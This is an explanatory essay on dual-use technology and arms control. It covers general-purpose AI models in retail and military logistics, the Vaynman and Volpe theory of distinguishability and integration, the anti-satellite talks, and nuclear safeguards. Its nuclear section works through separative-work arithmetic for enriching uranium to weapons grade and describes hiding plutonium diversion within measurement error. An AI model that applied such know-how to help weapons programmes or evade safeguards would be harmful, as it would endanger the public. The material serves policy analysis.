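# General-purpose AI and the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses

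## What dual-use technology is and why a frontier AI model is a hard case

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Examples include aircraft, rockets, nuclear reactors and many industrial chemicals. For about a century, states have tried to write rules that restrain the military use of these technologies and leave civilian use alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent case, and a hard one because a single AI model can schedule both a retailer's deliveries and an army's supplies.

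JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, moves more than ten million kinds of product through thousands of warehouses. In *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a planning assistant they built there from AI language models. A planner types a request, such as one for the computer department's November sales plan. The assistant looks up the department's usual procedure, splits the job into steps, writes the database queries and the analysis code, and revises the remaining steps as results come in. Planners spent about 40 percent less time on weekly data work, and the rate at which stock met orders rose by 2 to 3 percent.

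The US armed forces do much the same kind of planning. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official expected military logisticians to use it for "reconciling supply and maintenance updates, drafting transportation requirements".

A retailer and an army sending lorries out from a depot face the same textbook problem, vehicle routing. The planner wants the cheapest set of routes that brings each stop the load it needs, within a set period, without overloading any lorry. In symbols, the planner minimises $\sum c_{ij}x_{ij}$, where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of driving from stop $i$ to stop $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if a lorry drives that leg and 0 otherwise. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026)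 surveys how language models help: they turn a request in ordinary words into constraints and code, propose routes or search methods, and coordinate other software. Anything military about the task is in the data that the user supplies. The load may be shells instead of shoes, and the user can give a road under fire a very high $c_{ij}$, just as they would give a toll road a slightly higher one.

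### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjust the numbers that govern those calculations to improve the outputs. The finished numbers, called model weights, make up the trained model. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in operations. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Brussels think tank CFG, explains that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres.

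Whether civilians and soldiers use the same model weights depends on the product. In April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), users of the Pentagon's AI portal received Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google Cloud's most advanced commercial model. A defence official told Nextgov that engineers had built another product, ChatGPT Mil, "to be separate from the commercial model", which could mean that the weights differ or only that the servers and security around them do. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, so a supermarket and a supply battalion that download it get the same file.

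Either of them can then adapt it. Fine-tuning is further training that fits a model to particular tasks, and it costs little compared with the original training. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, one of the leading models of that year, on four sets of military questions: infantry and other combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each set at three settings for how long the models reason. Across the twelve comparisons, the small military model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

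Some of those ties are weak evidence. The cyber set has only 142 questions, and its margins of error are so wide that the test could miss a real gap. The developers also tested their own company's product and keep the questions secret. The largest set, with 5,000 questions, is better evidence, and there the tuned model did better at two settings and worse at one.

The fine-tuning changed little else, which matters more for arms control. On six public tests of general ability, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, the military version did significantly worse than the original in only one of eighteen comparisons. An inspector who tested it on civilian tasks would have seen an ordinary civilian model. Questions about infantry doctrine would not have identified it as military either, because GPT-5, a commercial product, answered such questions about as well.

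### Two senses of "dual-use"

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control now usually use it more broadly, for any technology with civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it refers more loosely to anything with a good intended use and a harmful unintended one, including non-military harms such as fraud or election interference.

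Lawmakers have mixed two senses of "dual-use". CFG takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and keeps to the civilian-military sense. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term more loosely to general-purpose models because of dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons, regardless of who might use them. The EU's AI Act does not describe models as dual-use. A criminal using a chatbot to write ransomware is a dual-use problem only in the looser sense, and a rule barring armies from using the chatbot would not prevent it.

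### Four places to draw a line

A rule can separate what is allowed from what is forbidden based on the object or material, a measured capability, the user, or the purpose.

A rule can restrict an object, a capability, a user or a purpose, and each kind needs a different check. When a swimming pool bans glass bottles, the attendant only has to see the bottle. EU law on electric bicycles concerns capability. A machine counts as a bicycle if its motor gives no more than 250 watts and cuts out at 25 kilometres an hour, but a faster one that looks the same counts as a motor vehicle, so telling them apart takes a test. A pharmacist who hands over a medicine only to the patient named on the prescription is applying a rule about the user, and can check it with papers. Britain's rules on diesel depend on purpose. A farmer may burn low-tax diesel in a tractor but not in a car on the road, although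 the fuel is the same. Nobody can see the purpose by looking at a fuel tank, so suppliers dye the low-tax diesel red, and inspectors who suspect a driver take a sample.

The diesel rule works because of the dye. A rule based on purpose comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is also the easiest to break undetected unless the forbidden use leaves a trace. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has such a rule but no equivalent of the dye. The company says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, yet, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, combatants have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Similarly, about ten years earlier, Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS.

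Treaties can combine several of these lines. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals, but its central definition, the general-purpose criterion, depends on what a chemical is for.

All four can be applied to AI, but each runs into a different problem. The natural object is the file of model weights, which is the same in civilian and military use. Existing export rules already have difficulty with this. CFG notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's regulation cover some software but exempt software that is "generally available to the public". Capability can be measured to some extent, since developers test their models, but a model that scores well in planning or programming is as useful to a retailer as to an army.

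Identifying the user looks like a more promising way to separate civilian from military uses. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows who its customers are, and the Pentagon's portal is a separate environment with its own accounts. Once the weights are public, the company no longer knows who is using the model, and even before then, a foreign government that wants reassurance doesn't have this information.

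Restricting a model by purpose requires a person or software to review what users ask, and a decision about what counts as military. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes the department's description of ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that most military work is of this routine, unclassified kind. A ban on all military purposes would therefore block a lot of payroll and contracting work, while a ban on combat alone would still allow the model to be used for an offensive's supply plan.

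### The claim that AI cannot be separated

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives one of the starkest statements of the claim that nuclear and chemical regimes can separate civilian from military activity, while general-purpose AI does not allow it. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds AI worse placed on every dimension that helped arms control succeed, with "dual-use inseparability" first on the list. The text is a preliminary working paper by a single consultant, who wrote it with the help of chatbots, so it is much more useful as a clear statement of the position than as evidence for it.

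Fujimoto and Benz argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that checking compliance with nuclear agreements rests on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can confirm. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study an AI model's weights to work out what it is doing cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

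That point is stronger on checking than on civilian use, because both missiles were weapons and the neutron detector never had to separate a weapon from something harmless. Sources also disagree about how much physical infrastructure AI needs. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrast nuclear weapons, which need heavy infrastructure, with AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. CFG stresses that training an advanced model takes a large, costly and power-hungry data centre, which is easier to trace than software. Each description is accurate for a different stage, since training takes bulky equipment but the model it produces is a compact file.

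*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) treats the separation of civilian from military uses as a matter of degree. It examines how a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build on it and its deployment each affect an observer's ability to tell civilian from military intentions, and it proposes measures to make the difference easier to see. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term distinguishability for how easily the two can be told apart, and they apply it to military technologies in general.

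Much of the argument depends on what "cannot be separated" means. It could mean that the civilian and military activities are the same. For the two delivery schedules, that is true of the weights but of almost nothing else, since the customers, data and destinations all differ. It could also mean that the activities differ but an outsider cannot observe the difference, or could observe it only by reading files that no army would show to a rival. Better instruments might reveal a difference that outsiders cannot now observe, but an army could still refuse to open its files. The nuclear side of the comparison needs the same care, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

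In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In November, the serving Secretary-General urged states to agree on AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

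An agency modeled on nuclear oversight lets states keep a technology for peaceful use if they accept inspections, which requires something inspectors can count or measure. If AI has nothing like that, the agency would have to either restrict civilian models along with military ones or leave military ones unrestricted.

Proposals for such an agency usually draw on three existing bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly by verifying the destruction of chemical weapons and inspecting industrial plants. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards for international civil flights and has no authority over military aircraft.

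## How to measure whether a technology can be separated

Foreign inspectors regularly visit uranium plants, but they don't search software companies for cyberweapons under any treaty. Uranium and software both have military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states accept controls on one and not the other. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference by two properties of a technology: distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If integration is high, they learn many unrelated secrets while they look.

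### Distinguishability

Vaynman and Volpe grade distinguishability as high or low after considering four attributes.

Physical characteristics are what an observer can see or measure. For example, a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. By contrast, some lethal biological agents that also have peaceful uses are too small to see.

The development pathway is the route from design to finished product. Between the world wars, shipyards built warships to special designs, while they mass-produced merchant ships with simpler steelwork, so foreign intelligence services could often tell what a yard was building.

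A product's deployment pattern is where and how its owners use it. A naval submarine can leave port and make a long underwater voyage by itself, while most research submarines need a mother ship nearby.

Conversion speed is how quickly someone could turn the civilian version of a technology into a weapon. Slow conversion gives other countries time to notice. A workshop can mount a gun on a pick-up truck with few other changes, but nobody could readily turn a 1960s weather satellite into a spy satellite, let alone a weapon.

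The four attributes can support different grades, and there is no formula for combining them. In the study's online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe ask the researcher to judge which attributes matter most for the technology and then choose one grade.

### Integration

Integration depends on two attributes, which Vaynman and Volpe borrow from economists' work on technologies such as the steam engine. The first is the range of uses. Nuclear technology has few uses, mainly electricity, bombs and medical isotopes, while ships and aircraft have hundreds. The second is marginal cost, the cost of producing and fielding one more unit. Cheap technologies spread further. For example, an American contractor charges roughly $300,000 to turn a Toyota into a high-end military truck, while a Bradley fighting vehicle costs about $5 million.

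A technology's military and civilian integration are graded separately. Armies use artillery widely, but it has almost no civilian uses beyond setting off avalanches safely. Chemistry is the reverse, with few military units handling chemical weapons but a chemical industry that supplies most of the economy.

### Detection against disclosure

Suppose two countries want to ban armed drones but keep unarmed ones. A factory that makes delivery drones could also make armed ones, so each country would want to inspect the other's civilian factories. The inspectors would see whether a factory was arming its drones, but they would also learn how many drones of any kind the country could build in a war and which buildings to bomb to stop production. They might also find a weakness in parts that the army's unarmed drones share, or learn details about the batteries that would help a competing company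 in their own country.

Any such agreement needs enough inspection to catch a serious violation, but each country will accept only so much before the secrets it loses outweigh what it gains from the ban. Low distinguishability raises the minimum inspection needed, and high integration lowers the maximum a country will accept. Once the minimum exceeds the maximum, the two countries cannot agree, even if both would be better off without the weapons.

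Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces.

Combining the two grades gives four zones.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
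|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Permissive zone: states need little extra inspection and risk little by allowing it | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them |
| High integration | Disclosure constraint: inspections are risky, but states can often manage with few or none | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them |

### The record of 24 technologies

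To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They started from existing lists of technologies, then read every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that they had not missed anything a treaty limited. They ended up with 24 technologies. Five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much that each counts as two episodes, which makes 29 episodes in all.

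For each episode, they graded the technology, recorded whether states tried to limit it, and searched the history for signs that detection or disclosure had caused trouble. They rate support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, and count none against it.

Only two episodes fall in the permissive zone, and both led to agreements. They are satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970, by which time missile silos no longer looked like space launch pads.

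Sixteen episodes, more than half the record, fall under the disclosure constraint. Most involve ordinary military hardware such as warships, tanks and aircraft. States reached some kind of agreement in all 16, though in three cases the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. In the other 13, states protected their secrets by restricting inspections or doing without them. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warship tonnage and had no inspections, because each navy could watch the others' shipyards. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors in but limited when and where they could go.

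Six episodes fall under the detection constraint. States agreed to treaties with intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology. In 1925, they banned only the use of early biological weapons in war, which is the easiest part to observe. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s because the Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States wanted. States never reached an agreement on early firearms or on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and Vaynman and Volpe could not tie the reasons to the technology.

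The dead zone contains biotechnology since 1953, cyberweapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970. The only new agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

### The anti-satellite talks, 1978 to 1989

The United States and the Soviet Union tried for about a decade to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. The United States had tested one in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite (Office of Technology Assessment, *ASAT Arms Control*, 1985). The Soviet Union ran a series of tests from 1968 to 1971. A second series, which began in 1976, worried American officials more, and in March 1977 President Carter proposed mutual restraint.

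Ten years earlier, space had been an easy subject for arms control. Satellites did few jobs and could barely manoeuvre. Many spy satellites flew over the poles so that their cameras covered new territory on each pass as the Earth turned, and this orbit tended to reveal their purpose. An American study concluded in 1966 that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. When the Outer Space Treaty banned such bombs the next year, the United States was content to rely on its own intelligence services to check compliance.

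By the late 1970s both properties had changed. New spacecraft could dock with a satellite, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Satellites were also becoming part of everyday military and commercial work. Militaries used them to guide conventional forces as well as to watch nuclear ones, and in the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors came to depend on them.

American and Soviet negotiators met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. The Soviet negotiators often asked to put the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, on the list of banned weapons. The Americans answered that they would never use it to attack satellites, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this. The Americans also suspected the Soviet Union of hiding weapons on its satellites. State Department historians also name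 the shuttle as an obstacle, along with disputes about how to define an anti-satellite capability.

The Vienna round ended without an agreement in June 1979, the same month the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe see this as evidence that the technology blocked the satellite talks, since relations were good enough for a deal on missiles. They also say that diplomacy had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. *ASAT Arms Control* describes a less final ending, in which both delegations wanted to consult at home and agreed on how either could ask to resume the talks.

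In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo for the US National Security Council, Stearman (1981) thought the shuttle's performance had prompted the offer, because the Soviet Union tended to seek arms control when it saw the United States pulling ahead. The United States turned the proposal down.

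A 1984 report from the Reagan administration to Congress described both problems that create the dead zone. Many systems built for other purposes could attack a satellite, so the United States could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons. Inspections might help, but they could expose secret American space systems and harm civilian uses of space. When talks resumed later in the decade, American officials still thought a ban would need on-site inspectors, and they would not accept the risk. The talks failed again, although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on elaborate inspections for missiles in 1987.

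In the letter he sent to Congress with the report, President Reagan gave two obstacles besides verification: threats to American satellites came from many sources, and Soviet satellites could themselves threaten American forces by finding targets for Soviet weapons (Reagan Library, 1984). The second is a reason to want an anti-satellite weapon even if a ban were easy to verify. In a March 1986 statement, the administration said it needed its own weapon to offset a Soviet monopoly (Reagan Library, 1986).

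A government that wants to build a weapon has an incentive to stress how hard a ban would be to verify. The comparison with missiles does not remove this doubt, because the United States may have wanted limits on missiles more. Vaynman and Volpe also use the 1984 report as evidence both that space technology was hard to distinguish and that this difficulty stopped the talks.

### How far the evidence goes

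The link between distinguishability and agreement is the best-supported part of the theory. States reached at least one agreement in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technology, but in only 4 of the 11 with indistinguishable technology. This count is crude because it leaves out how states monitored each agreement, which Vaynman and Volpe also examine, and counts weak agreements the same as strong ones. For early drones, the main agreement was an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict exports, which did not limit how many drones those countries could build.

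The evidence on integration is weaker. Among the 11 indistinguishable episodes, states reached agreements in three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. That gap depends on a debatable decision to count chemical technology as low integration. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical grades (hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration), but Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals under the detection constraint, with the low-integration cases, and biotechnology in the dead zone, with the high-integration ones. Across all episodes, 11 have different grades for military and civilian integration, and chemicals are the only one of these that they group with low integration.

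They justify this by pointing to the small role of chemical weapons in armed forces, since they assume governments care most about military secrets. But biological weapons play an equally small role. If chemicals were grouped with biotechnology, states would have reached agreements in two of five episodes with low integration and two of six with high integration, which are similar rates. The dead zone would also contain the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with intrusive inspections.

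Some of the grades could also have been different. Vaynman and Volpe move drones from high to low distinguishability in 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. They acknowledge that some advanced military drones still looked nothing like civilian ones after that. Another researcher might have chosen a later year, or graded large and small drones separately.

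The closest comparisons for a technology that both soldiers and civilians use widely are the four dead-zone episodes with high integration on both sides: cyberweapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. None led to a new agreement, which fits the theory. But the appendix records no attempt to limit ordinary motor vehicles, so the lack of an agreement on them doesn't reflect a failed attempt. Vaynman and Volpe still rate motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, while they rate hypersonic vehicles, which also lack an agreement, as neutral.

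That leaves three real tests, and politics may partly explain the result of each. For example, Russia repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States consistently opposed them. The United States could have done so because it worried about inspection or because it believed it was ahead.

The study also leaves out technologies that are neither weapons nor weapon carriers, such as electricity, microprocessors, railways and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe gave trial grades to twelve of these and rated ten as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including them would have made the theory look better, because no treaty limits them. But states had little to gain from limiting them, so Vaynman and Volpe thought counting them would exaggerate the effect of technology.

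### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. AI is also likely to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so states would fear that even limited access could expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe think this problem would remain even if governments were equally strong, understood the technology well and agreed that limits would benefit everyone.

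This is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe call AI an enabling technology, a kind their selection rule excludes. Their description of the inspection problem also needs updating for today's models, because a state could give an inspector all of a model's code and weights without revealing what it uses the model for.

The forecast also depends on current inspection methods, because the theory holds monitoring ability constant to isolate the effect of the technology. A method that could confirm compliance without revealing anything else would let states accept much more checking, however widely they used AI. A technology can also move between zones, as rockets and satellites did in opposite directions around 1970, and the stages of AI that *The GPT Dilemma* distinguishes could fall in different zones.

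### Limiting behaviour instead of possession

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate use rather than development or possession. Observers would then look for the effects of an action, which may be visible from outside, instead of inspecting laboratories. The drawback is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

The SALT agreements of the 1970s offer a precedent from space. In them, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance. As *ASAT Arms Control* points out, the promise did not stop either side from developing, testing or deploying weapons that could destroy those satellites. It only barred them from using such weapons against satellites that verified the agreements. According to Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, every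 major arms control agreement since then, up to New START in 2010, has included a similar promise, but the principle is now at risk.

Similar rules for cyberweapons have had only slightly more success than proposals to ban the weapons. The United States and China agreed in 2015 to curb industrial espionage, and in 2021 the members of the United Nations endorsed norms against some state-sponsored attacks. The norms are not binding and have no means of verification.

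A country usually notices when it loses contact with a satellite, even if it cannot immediately tell why, but the use of AI may leave no such sign. If an army bombs a hospital, investigators can establish that it broke the laws of war without knowing whether an AI model helped to choose the target. A ban on using AI to choose targets would be much harder to check, because the damage would look the same whether or not AI was used.

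## Nuclear energy and the control of weapons-usable material

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons depend on the same reaction. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow as fast as possible.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, so fuel companies enrich the uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing can each supply either a power programme or a bomb programme.

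### The 1946 plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted an international system to control the technology. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, turned to a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

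The board first considered letting each country develop atomic energy under a ban on bombs, with inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously rejected this. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. An operator could also exploit a discovery unknown to the inspectors. Above all, the board expected countries to compete in building plants that they could easily turn to making bombs, and to suspect each other of doing so.

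The board proposed instead that an international agency should run the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to countries and companies. It classed an activity as dangerous if it helped with finding raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though nobody can make a bomb from ore alone.

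| Dangerous: for the international agency | Safe: open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors with denatured fuel |
| Making and separating plutonium | Power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

Chemical companies denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable but leaves it useful as a solvent. The board hoped to do the same to nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would spoil the fuel for bombs but not for reactors. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. The board estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

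The public overestimated the protection offered by denaturing, which adds an isotope to nuclear material to make it harder to use in bombs. In April 1946 the Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, to correct the misunderstanding. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plant, it would need only months.

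The safe reactors depended on the dangerous plants for their fuel. For each kilowatt from a safe reactor, the board expected about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the international agency would have to run the plants producing roughly half of all atomic power. The board also warned that technical progress would keep moving the line between safe and dangerous.

The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Countries went on to build their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors.

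### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) relies on national nuclear programmes with international inspection, the combination that the board had rejected. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

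No article of the treaty forbids enrichment or reprocessing. A member can mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors and separate plutonium, as long as it declares the material and does not use it for an explosive. The board had listed all of these activities as dangerous. The treaty's prohibition begins close to the finished bomb, and inspectors need to notice if material starts to be diverted towards making one.

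### Counting the material

The IAEA decides how much nuclear material matters using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, which helps it decide how often to inspect.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
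|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from other unused forms, 1 to 3 months from used fuel |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Natural uranium (about 0.7 percent) | 10 tonnes of uranium | 3 to 12 months |

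The International Atomic Energy Agency's estimates of how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the amounts of plutonium and high-enriched uranium the agency treats as enough for a weapon are not technically defensible, and that a capable designer could manage with less.

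These rules still reflect part of the denaturing idea. Low-enriched uranium contains so much uranium-238 that a country has to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. The idea largely failed for plutonium. The agency applies the same 8 kg threshold to nearly all plutonium, except plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238.

Safeguards work much like a stocktake in a shop. The operator records what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors compare the records with their own counts and measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They can count fuel assemblies one by one, but gas and powder are harder to track because some always stays in the pipes and filters. The gap between the records and the stock is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

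$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{closing stock}$$

Measurement errors keep the difference between recorded and measured plutonium from being exactly zero. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1 percent comes to 8 kg, or one significant quantity. A country could try to hide the removal of plutonium within that error by taking a little at a time.

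Checking declared nuclear material also cannot reveal facilities that a country has kept secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access.

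### How far civilian enrichment goes

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover with less, called tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If $F$, $P$ and $T$ are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$ are their shares of uranium-235, the work is

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

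The function $V$ is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a batch becomes purer in either one.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, a level suitable for weapons, from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so the feed must be

$$F = \frac{0.9 - 0.003}{0.00711 - 0.003} \approx 218 \text{ kg},$$

which leaves about 217 kg of tails. The work is then

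$$W \approx 1.758 + (217.25 \times 5.771) - (218.25 \times 4.869) \approx 193 \text{ units}.$$

If the plant first enriches the uranium to 4.5 percent, a normal level for power reactors, it needs about 23.6 kg of this fuel to make 1 kg at 90 percent. This assumes that the second stage's tails have the same composition as natural uranium and are fed back into the first stage. By the same formula, each kilogram at 4.5 percent takes 6.23 units, so the first stage takes about 147 of the 193 units. If the second stage also strips its tails down to 0.3 percent, the first stage takes 133 units, which is still more than two thirds of the total.

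| Level reached | Uranium needed at that level for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work done so far | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 23.6 kg | 147 units | 76 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 177 units | 92 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 189 units | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 kg | 193 units | 100 percent |

The early stages of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 4.5 percent uranium-235 has about 21, so enrichment to that level has already removed about 119 of the 140.

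A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has done about three quarters of the enrichment for a bomb without breaking the treaty, though it would still have to make the metal and build a working weapon. Civilian enrichment plants are also large by military standards. A big power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that fuel to 4.5 percent takes about 125,000 separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of uranium-235 at 90 percent takes about 5,400.

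### India's test in 1974

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, and its agreement with Canada limited the reactor to peaceful purposes but did not provide for IAEA inspections.

The Indian government called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear assistance. American and Soviet engineers had spent years testing nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals and releasing natural gas, so India's description was more plausible then than it sounds now. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members without nuclear weapons a share of any benefits from peaceful explosions.

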